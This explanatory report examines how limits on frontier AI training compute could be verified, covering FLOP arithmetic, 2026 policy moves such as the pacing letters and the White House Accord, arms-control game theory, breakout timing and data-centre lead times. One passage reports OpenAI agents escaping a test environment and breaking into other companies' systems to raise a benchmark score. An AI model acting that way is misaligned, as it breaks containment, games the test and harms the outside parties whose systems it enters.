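# Verifiable limits on frontier AI training compute: escrowed funds, research-stage limits and lead times

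## What would a commitment on training compute limit, and who is asking for one?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A state or company that commits to limiting it promises to keep that number under an agreed ceiling, or to hold back the chips, buildings or experiments that would push it past the ceiling. People who want such limits worry that developers are making AI systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that any developer will fall behind if it slows down alone. Naval and nuclear powers faced the same difficulty in the twentieth century, when each would hold back only if it could tell that the others were doing so. Two methods from that period might carry over to AI. One is for a party to hold construction money in reserve, or place it on deposit, while a promise lasts. The other is to apply a limit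 at the research stage, before a full-scale programme exists.

### Chips, clusters and operations

To train a model, a developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer feeds it text and other data in batches, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the network's predictions. All of this is arithmetic on decimal numbers, and each operation is called a FLOP. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

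AI chips do many of these operations in parallel. The usual yardstick is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. It performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the H100's speed as two. A cluster is a set of chips, often tens of thousands, with links fast enough for all of them to work on one model. A data centre is the building that houses clusters and supplies their electricity and cooling.

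The total for a training run follows from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Chips run below their theoretical speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data, and utilisation is the share of that speed they reach. An H100's theoretical speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

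Anyone drafting a limit has to decide which part of that formula to cap. Fifty thousand chips running for 200 days reach the same total, so a ceiling on FLOP does not limit the size of a cluster, and a ceiling on cluster size limits only how fast a developer accumulates FLOP. For a standard language model, training compute can also be estimated as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training. An inspector who knew both numbers could use this estimate to check a figure the developer had calculated from its chips.

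The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, uses only part of a developer's compute. Before that run, the developer carries out research experiments, including small runs that test a new method, runs that fail, and medium-sized runs that help predict how the large one will turn out. Together these experiments can use more compute than the final run. Chips are also used for inference, which means running a finished model to serve users. Much of the hardware can switch between these jobs, and the line between inference and research has blurred. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An accountant would count this work as inference, even though it contributes to building the next model.

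### Why compute, and what a compute limit misses

A developer needs people, ideas, data and compute to make a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability. Ideas spread in conversation and anyone can copy data, but compute requires physical hardware that is expensive and uses a lot of power. A hundred thousand H100s cost about $3 billion and draw about 150 megawatts, including cooling and networking, which is roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Compute is also easier to limit because few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. This concentration will probably decrease as China builds its own supply chain around Huawei.

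But people want to limit capability, and compute tracks it only loosely. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. Then a ceiling of C FLOP, left unchanged for t months, permits a capability that would have required C × 2^(t/h) FLOP at the start. If h is eight months, the ceiling is effectively eight times higher after two years. h may shrink if AI systems take over more of the research.

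Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies of it, which uses inference compute but adds nothing to the training total. Or they can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), so that part of its capability comes from compute that somebody else used. A fixed ceiling therefore restrains a frontier developer more than a close follower, and the parties would have to lower it periodically to keep it effective.

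### Where in a programme a limit can apply

| Stage | What the developer does | What a limit could hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Tries new methods on small models | Experiments above a set size or of a set kind |
| Test runs | Trains medium-sized versions to predict how the full one will behave | The size of the largest trial |
| Construction | Orders chips, secures power, builds data centres | Spending, sites, megawatts or installed H100-equivalents |
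| Full-scale training | Carries out the final training run | Total FLOP per model |
| Use | Runs the model for customers and for its own staff | Release, number of copies, or use in AI research |

A company builds next year's data centre while it trains this year's model and runs experiments for the next one, so a limit at one stage does not stop work at the others. A data centre or a training run of 10^26 FLOP is large and easy to describe in a treaty, but by the time it exists, money, jobs and contracts depend on it. Experiments come before most of that, but they are small, cheap and hard to tell from ordinary research.

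A commitment is a promise specific enough that someone could break it. Verification is collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping that promise. Escrow is money or assets that a third party holds, or that a rule locks, until the parties meet agreed conditions. It can be a reserve fund, which is construction money that a government or company has approved but will spend only if talks fail or the other side builds. It can also be a forfeitable deposit, which a party loses if inspectors find that it broke its promise. A research-stage limit applies to experiments, tests or small-scale development, before full-scale building or training begins. The value of each depends on lead time, the time from a decision to a usable result such as a working data centre, and on breakout time, the time a cheater needs to gain the advantage that the limit should prevent.

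### Who asked for what in 2026

The broadest demand came from outside the laboratories. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, launched an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have a way to slow or pause frontier AI development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

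A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps each company and country from slowing on its own, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the word "compute" does not appear in the letter. On the first evening, one reader counted 1,095 names from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4 per cent of those companies' staff. The total later reached 1,324, according to a count quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the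 letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers he had spoken to wanted the ability to pause, backed by a third party, rather than a pause itself.

In September the requests became more direct. The lead authors of three state AI safety laws, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the laboratories to pace development together. Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, if it were more capable, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over the entire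 internet. The essay sets out three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to give evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

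None of Amodei's three steps includes a FLOP figure. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. Existing laws use FLOP thresholds to decide which developers have duties such as risk assessment, but they don't cap anyone's training. So the people with most influence over frontier training have asked for slower progress and a way to arrange it, and a ceiling on training compute is one possible way. Some researchers want much more. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told The Indian Express, in *The AI safety debate*, that the world needs an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development".

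The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, responded within days. President Trump said the United States had to stay ahead of China and called fears of an AI takeover "a hoax". At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies on 13 September, President Xi proposed a China-led community to build and share open-source AI. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) noted that the other members left the proposal out of their joint declaration. Xi's plan would spread capable models more widely and includes no limit on anyone's training. When the two presidents met in Washington later that month, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, while Trump had said of the technology before the meeting, "I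 want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's clauses, which describe four layers of control at each company: monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment; an internal team that checks the monitoring; an independent external auditor; and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agree to meet and set common standards.

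All four layers concern how models behave and how companies supervise them, and none limits FLOP, chips, clusters or data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reported that Trump repeated his support for the rapid expansion of data centres on the day of the signing.

The accord is a weak commitment even on the matters it covers. A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, judged it by that committee's legal standard, which requires an agreement to be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and that wording gives nobody a way to prove a breach. The text ends with a statement that the companies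 are committed to the measures, but it attaches no penalty, and Trump called it morally binding. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

On 3 December, officials and companies added deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it said, but none of them concerns compute.

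### The case against a limit

Trump bases his objection on the American lead, which he puts at one to two years. After the summit with Xi, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This argument has wide support as a case against slowing down alone, and the signatories of the July letter also make it. But Trump added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Any verified limit requires some opening up, so a leader who holds this view has a reason to refuse even a limit that binds both sides equally.

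David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspects the companies' motives. He called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newcomers, and said that a company frightened by its own models can simply hold them back: "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also argues that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and points out that Meta delayed its own AI agent without demanding that rivals do the same. OpenAI's response to its security incidents gives this argument some support, because it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without waiting for a treaty. But that pause was temporary and followed a public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence that a company would hold back for a year while competitors trained larger models.

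Others think the danger is too small to justify the cost. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that a limit would restrict, advised "Run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The cost would be large. Axios estimated that about 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55 per cent of American voters said that slowing AI development would be good.

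The objection in China is that a slowdown on American terms would lock in American dominance. *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites experts who call the debate a "silent AI Cold War" meant to contain China. They can point to Amodei's own position. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he calls for agreement but also supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. A government that expects its rival to keep restricting its access to chips has little reason to promise to use fewer of them.

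Amodei also rejects a complete stop, which the November essay calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei concedes even a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach. Yet Amodei thinks any lasting global slowdown would need some agreement with China. The model is Cold War arms control, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*.

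## When would a rival keep such a promise?

No court can make the United States or China honour a ceiling on training compute, so each would keep to one only while it judged that better than breaking it. That judgement depends on what each side wants, what it can see of the other, and how quickly it can act on what it sees.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show briefly what each side wants. Each of two rivals, A and B, can either hold back (train nothing above the ceiling) or build (go past it). In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

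### What the rivals want

Suppose first that each side prefers to build whatever the other does.

| | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A plain promise to hold back doesn't change the outcome, because each side still gains by breaking it. A conditional promise ("we hold back for as long as you do") can work if the two face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. A side that breaks it then gets 4 until the other responds and 2 afterwards, instead of a steady 3.

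If the table changes slightly, so that each side values the race at 3 and mutual restraint at 2, both would rather race and they have nothing to agree on. Political scientists call this Deadlock. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, sees American arms control in roughly these terms, arguing that the United States wants to preserve the status quo, its adversaries want to overturn it, and these opposed aims leave no room for a meaningful agreement.

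Now suppose each side wants to build only if the other builds.

| | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, and the only reason to build is fear that the other will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 4q + (1 − q) to A and building is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). A therefore holds back whenever q is above one half. The conditional promise works as reassurance, so threats add little, and each side needs evidence that the other is keeping its word. The complaint in the July letter is that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. That fits both this table and the prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell from it whether a limit would need punishments or only good information.

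In the last case, A believes that even a short lead would be decisive. B's values stay as they were.

| | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 20, 1 | 2, 2 |

A ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, but building alone is worth 20 to A instead of 4, and it ends the contest, so B can't punish A later. Suppose B has a probability p of catching a breach early enough to turn it into an ordinary race, which is worth 2 to A. Compliance is worth 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 2p + 4(1 − p) from cheating, so compliance is at least as good when p is one half or more. Here A expects 2p + 20(1 − p), so p has to be at least 17/18, or about 94 per cent.

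Many people hold this belief, including participants in the US–China race who, according to Lawfare, think that whoever wins will "rule the world". Patience makes cooperation harder in this case, although it helps in an ordinary repeated dilemma. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) modelled rivals who could eliminate each other, and found in a laboratory experiment that conflict became more likely when the future mattered more, because the winner enjoys the prize for longer.

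*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI agreement relying on verification alone would be unstable if states thought a brief, large breach could bring a decisive advantage before anyone responded. But it adds that with near-real-time verification, only breaches that succeed extremely fast, perhaps within hours, would remain a concern.

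A leader with this belief has little reason to sign. According to an article on monitoring training compute in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists, and a bargain would probably be most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last. Trump's remark about not opening up when you are leading is what one would expect from a leader who is sure the lead will last.

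### Restraint without trust

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) argued that rivals can limit their arms without trusting each other or even signing a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union could both lose from a war, so a gain for one was not always a loss for the other. Schelling thought this shared interest was enough to make limits possible, and that pretending to trust each other would only obscure it.

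In this account, the main deterrent to breaking any arms agreement is each side's expectation that the other will abstain only if it does too. A signature adds little. Schelling's example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way. Neither side had signed anything or gained a right to inspect, but each probably expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

Informal restraint of this kind requires each side to recognise the limit from the other's behaviour, so the limit should be obvious and all-or-nothing. "No nuclear weapons" is easier to keep to than "no nuclear weapons above a certain size". A ceiling of so many FLOP is hard to recognise, because one training run looks much like another from outside and two governments may count operations differently. A numerical ceiling therefore has to be written down, with counting rules. A stop to all new frontier runs would be a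 clearer limit, but it would require both sides to give up far more.

Schelling also explained how ignorance can drive a race. If each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles, both can stop at a modest level when they know the true numbers. Otherwise, each has to build against its worst guess of the other's total. The same should hold for rivals who are guessing how many chips the other has.

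One objection is that the Soviet Union ended the three-year pause in September 1961 with a large series of tests. It had prepared them in secret, as TIME recalled shortly before the Senate debated the 1963 test ban treaty. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Schelling had partly answered this objection in advance by calling the pause tentative and conditional and adding that a signed agreement might be no less so. The sanction also worked as described, since the United States did resume testing. But the Soviet Union was alone in testing in the atmosphere for several months, because only it had prepared. A promise that covers only the final act, and not preparation for it, allows such a head start unless each side stays ready to resume.

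Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers negotiated both to seek a stable nuclear balance and to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. This weakens Schelling's account of the motive more than his account of the mechanism. It also suggests that two AI leaders might agree on a limit partly to keep others from catching up, which would make everyone else less willing to accept it.

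### Why patient rivals bargain harder

Schelling's mechanism depends on both sides caring about the future. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that caring about the future can hinder cooperation as well as help it. States have to settle on an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are usually several agreements that both sides would prefer to having none.

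Take enforcement first. In Fearon's model an agreement gives a state a benefit of z per year. Cheating gives it a per year until the other side detects the breach and responds, which takes Δ years. After that cooperation ends for good, at a cost of c per year. The state discounts the future at a rate r. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

r × Δ ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z))

With a = 2, c = 1, z = 0.5 and r = 10 per cent a year (invented values), the right-hand side is ln 2, or 0.69, so the agreement survives a detection delay of up to 6.9 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it would survive a delay of almost 14 years. Patient rivals in an ordinary repeated dilemma can therefore tolerate slow detection, because the punishment lasts so long.

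But patience makes bargaining take longer. Fearon models bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred version of the deal until one gives in. A patient state gains more from better terms, because it will enjoy them for longer, and loses less by waiting. In Fearon's example, a 10 per cent discount rate gives an average wait of one year. By the same formula, halving the rate doubles the wait.

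The model's most obvious weakness is that it allows only two possible deals. Real negotiators can split the difference, and in standard models where they do so with full information, they agree at once. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer here, but replies that full information is rare. When neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, each may hold out to show that it can do without one, however finely they can divide the gains. Tingley later found a related effect in the laboratory, where a higher chance of meeting again led to more wasteful outcomes when bargaining strength shifted over time.

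The early Cold War fits the argument reasonably well. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Other scholars have read such statements as Deadlock. Fearon reads them as holding out, meaning that Dulles thought the race was costly but expected better terms later. An American government that believes it leads in AI by a year or two could reason the same way, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was in Deadlock or holding out.

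Fearon also predicts that when states expect no deal could be enforced, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements, or not bargain at all. The record of 2026 looks much like this, with calls for verification tools and a channel for reporting incidents.

A permanent ceiling on compute would lock in whatever ratio of chips the parties accepted, so they would bargain hard over it. A ceiling that must be renewed every year would put less at stake in each negotiation, but each side would also have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

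### What monitoring gives away

Patience doesn't help a state that can't see what its rival is doing. The simple remedy is to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do so because inspectors who can confirm compliance also learn things that would help in a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state might arm and another wants to know whether it has. The first state must be open enough for monitoring to deter cheating, but not so open that the second would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible. Where spies and satellites suffice, the states can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, which allows inspections. If monitoring reveals only whether the state is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting it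 is to cheat, because both sides save the cost of the race.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries:

- Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in plain sight. They failed to limit air forces, since civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers. Checking would have meant inspections, and Britain feared that these would expose how far its military stocks had run down.
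- Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.
- In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for medium-range missiles, then decided that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

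Governments may use worries about monitoring as an excuse. Fearon found that in the same Cold War talks, American military objections of this kind often hid a dislike of the terms. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it without paying for a race, and that hawks can block a deal only because no acceptable inspection would satisfy them. The missile treaty supports their view, since the parties were still arguing about inspections after settling the other terms. But Coe and Vaynman's argument assumes that rivals can divide the gains from avoiding a race. A state that expects to win everything may see nothing to divide, so the argument is weakest where a lead looks decisive.

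A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide, so a limit on buildings might need few inspectors. A limit on FLOP concerns what happens inside, where the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military, much as an aircraft factory can make both civilian and military planes. War on the Rocks points out that a monitor who checked the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

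The article proposes designing records that prove compliance and reveal nothing else. It is still unclear whether anyone can do that against a determined state, and AI makes it harder because better analysis extracts more secrets from data that looks harmless. Handing verification to a neutral body helps only if neither side can infiltrate it, as the United States infiltrated the inspection body in Iraq.

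### The timing condition

Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a cheater only if the consequences of being caught outweigh the gains from cheating, so good monitoring is not enough by itself. Those consequences can include adverse world opinion, political measures by the injured state, military measures that restore the position it would have had without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

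Count the days from the start of a breach. The other side learns of it once the detection time has passed, and its answer takes effect after the response time as well. If the cheater already has a decisive advantage by then, the answer comes too late and the cheater has collected the 20 in the third table. If not, the cheater ends up in a race worth 2, having given up compliance worth 3. So the promise holds only if

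detection time + response time < breakout time

In Fearon's repeated game, a long punishment can make up for slow detection. But if a rival gains a decisive lead by cheating, the other side can no longer punish it, so the cheating has to be detected before then.

The deadline depends on how the other side plans to respond. If it plans to stop a forbidden training run, for example by sanctions or sabotage, it has to succeed before the run ends. If it plans to match the run with an equal one of its own, it will finish behind the cheater by the detection time plus the response time. Matching is enough only if a lead that long would not be decisive.

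Detection is also a matter of chance. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a pause between a leader and a follower in which findings arrive at random. With payoffs of 3.2 for a successful breakout, 2.5 for cooperation and 1.0 for a race, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. Relying on so low a chance sounds unsafe, because a rival who cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

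The deadline also gets shorter if both sides stop training but keep installing chips, because a cheat who starts later has more computing power and needs less time. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. Gan chose the payoffs rather than measuring them, so the dates mean little by themselves, but the trend doesn't depend on the payoffs. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up even faster, taking 4.4 months if it starts six months behind.

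Gan's model also shows that the fear of AI that leads people to favour a limit can make the limit harder to enforce. A conditional promise to pause relies on the threat to resume the race if the other side cheats. A government that thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe may prefer to stay paused even after it catches a rival cheating, and the rival can work this out. If a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, no amount of monitoring deters cheating at the start of the model's pause. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made racing less dangerous.

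### An illustrative case

To illustrate how long these times might be, suppose two rivals each have 2 million H100-equivalents in service and another 2 million under construction. Both promise not to carry out any training run above 10^27 FLOP. Each is tempted to break the promise for a run of 10^28 FLOP, ten times the limit.

At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100-equivalent does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. All 2 million together do 2 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A run of 10^28 FLOP therefore takes 10^28 / (8 × 10^20) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. If the cheater hides a tenth of its chips and uses only those, the run takes ten times as long.

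| Chips used | Useful FLOP/s | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tenth (200,000) | 8 × 10^19 | 145 days | 1,450 days |
| All in service (2 million) | 8 × 10^20 | 14.5 days | 145 days |
| All after construction (4 million) | 1.6 × 10^21 | 7 days | 72 days |

These figures assume that one run can use every chip efficiently and that the cheater drops all its other work, so they are close to the fastest possible.

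A secret run on the hidden tenth of the chips would take about four years, giving the other side a long time to find it. A secret head start would also help little, because 100 days of hidden training would shorten a later run on all the chips by only 10 days. The greater danger is that a rival uses its whole declared stock for the forbidden run. That run would stay within the ceiling for its first two weeks, so an inspector who only counted FLOP could detect no breach until about 130 days before the run finished.

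Suppose the other side learns of the run on day 30 and needs 60 more days to agree on a response and carry it out. On day 90 it can still stop a run that ends on day 145. If it matches the run instead, it finishes on day 235, and for 90 days only the cheater has the stronger model. The promise does not forbid finishing the data centres for the second 2 million chips. Once those chips are in service, the same forbidden run ends on day 72, 18 days before the response.

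## How long does it take to add training compute, and how fast can existing compute be redirected?

In the example above, the forbidden run finished before the other side could respond because a second block of 2 million chips came into service. A real rival would need chips, electricity and a building to do the same, and could start only when the last of these was ready. But a rival that already has enough chips serving its customers can train on those instead, without waiting for any of the three.

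### Chips

New chip factories are among the slowest parts of the supply chain to add. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Plants for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, usually take around two years. The wait for new factories is a bigger obstacle than their cost. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could cover everything TSMC had invested in the previous three years.

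Existing factories can raise their output much faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the quarter before. The newer chips are also faster, so the computing power Broadcom shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly enough to fill two of the world's largest data centres. Epoch assumes that chips then take about a quarter to go from sale to use.

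### Electricity

In most of the United States, getting power to a data centre takes longer than building its shell. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell and cites the property firm JLL for an average wait for power of four years.

Part of that wait is for the large transformers that bring the grid's high voltage down to a level a data centre can use. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for these in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. A year later PwC's analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). Some brokers dispute that there is a real shortage and blame the way utilities buy. If they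 are right, a buyer who looks beyond its usual suppliers would wait less than these averages.

A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating its own power, usually with gas turbines, but these also have long waits. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute wrote in March 2026 that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months. The average wait in 2021 was about two years, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported in The Vanguard USA. In December 2026 GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, was selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*.

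### Buildings, and what the site records show

Developers have shortened the building stage more than any other. According to a second-hand account in TBPN Digest (2026), Meta's older data centre design took two to two and a half years to build, its successor took 12 to 15 months, and the company is now aiming for six months with large tents. An investor report by BOND says xAI fitted out its first Colossus data centre in a former Electrolux factory in 122 days, after being told it would take 24 months.

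The best evidence on whole data center sites comes from Epoch AI, which dates each stage from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures build time from when land clearing or construction becomes visible. It counts a site as operational at the first sign of electrical load, or when images show a finished building with cooling and power equipment. When it lacks better evidence, it assumes a site starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for installing racks and connecting the network.

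Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power by working out its electrical capacity from the number and size of its coolers, then inferring how many chips that capacity could run. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an estimate of IT power (the electricity for the computers alone) falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The dates can also be wrong by months. In April 2026 Epoch halved its figure for the working capacity of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, after a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there.

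The table draws on three Epoch AI sources: *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Colossus 2* (on xAI's second site, in Memphis, Tennessee) and *Huawei Horinger* (on a site in Inner Mongolia, China). The latest total for Colossus 2 comes from the front page of Epoch AI's data centre database.

| | Abilene | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land clearing begins | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2023 |
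| First part operational | September 2025 | October 2025 | June 2025 |
| Months between | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| H100-equivalents at that point | 127,000 | 278,000 | 19,000 |
| Latest H100-equivalents | 1,019,000 (November 2026) | 1,475,000 (November 2026) | 81,000 (August 2026) |
| Latest IT power | 824 MW | 1,246 MW | 170 MW |

These times exclude whatever the builder arranged before clearing the land. Abilene had a 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022, which was enough for the first two buildings after an expansion. At Colossus 2, xAI started with an existing building and put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. So a determined builder needs eight months if it already has a building and has found its power equipment. A builder starting from nothing should expect to need far longer.

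### China has the power and lacks the chips

From the start of site clearing to the latest estimate, Colossus 2 added an average of about 70,000 H100-equivalents a month, Abilene about 35,000 and Horinger about 2,400. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's computing power at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. After the latest additions to Colossus 2, the figure is nearer 5 per cent.

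Chips are the main bottleneck in China, while electricity is the main one in America, according to a summary of the report in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The site figures fit this. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power and Abilene about 1,240, so a Chinese data centre with the same electricity supply does roughly 40 per cent of the computing. China can put up buildings quickly. Most of one data centre park in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, went up in two years, according to CNN reporting in Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. But each building at Horinger has taken about two years from the start of work on its shell to near-full operation, and Epoch doesn't expect the sixth until February 2028.

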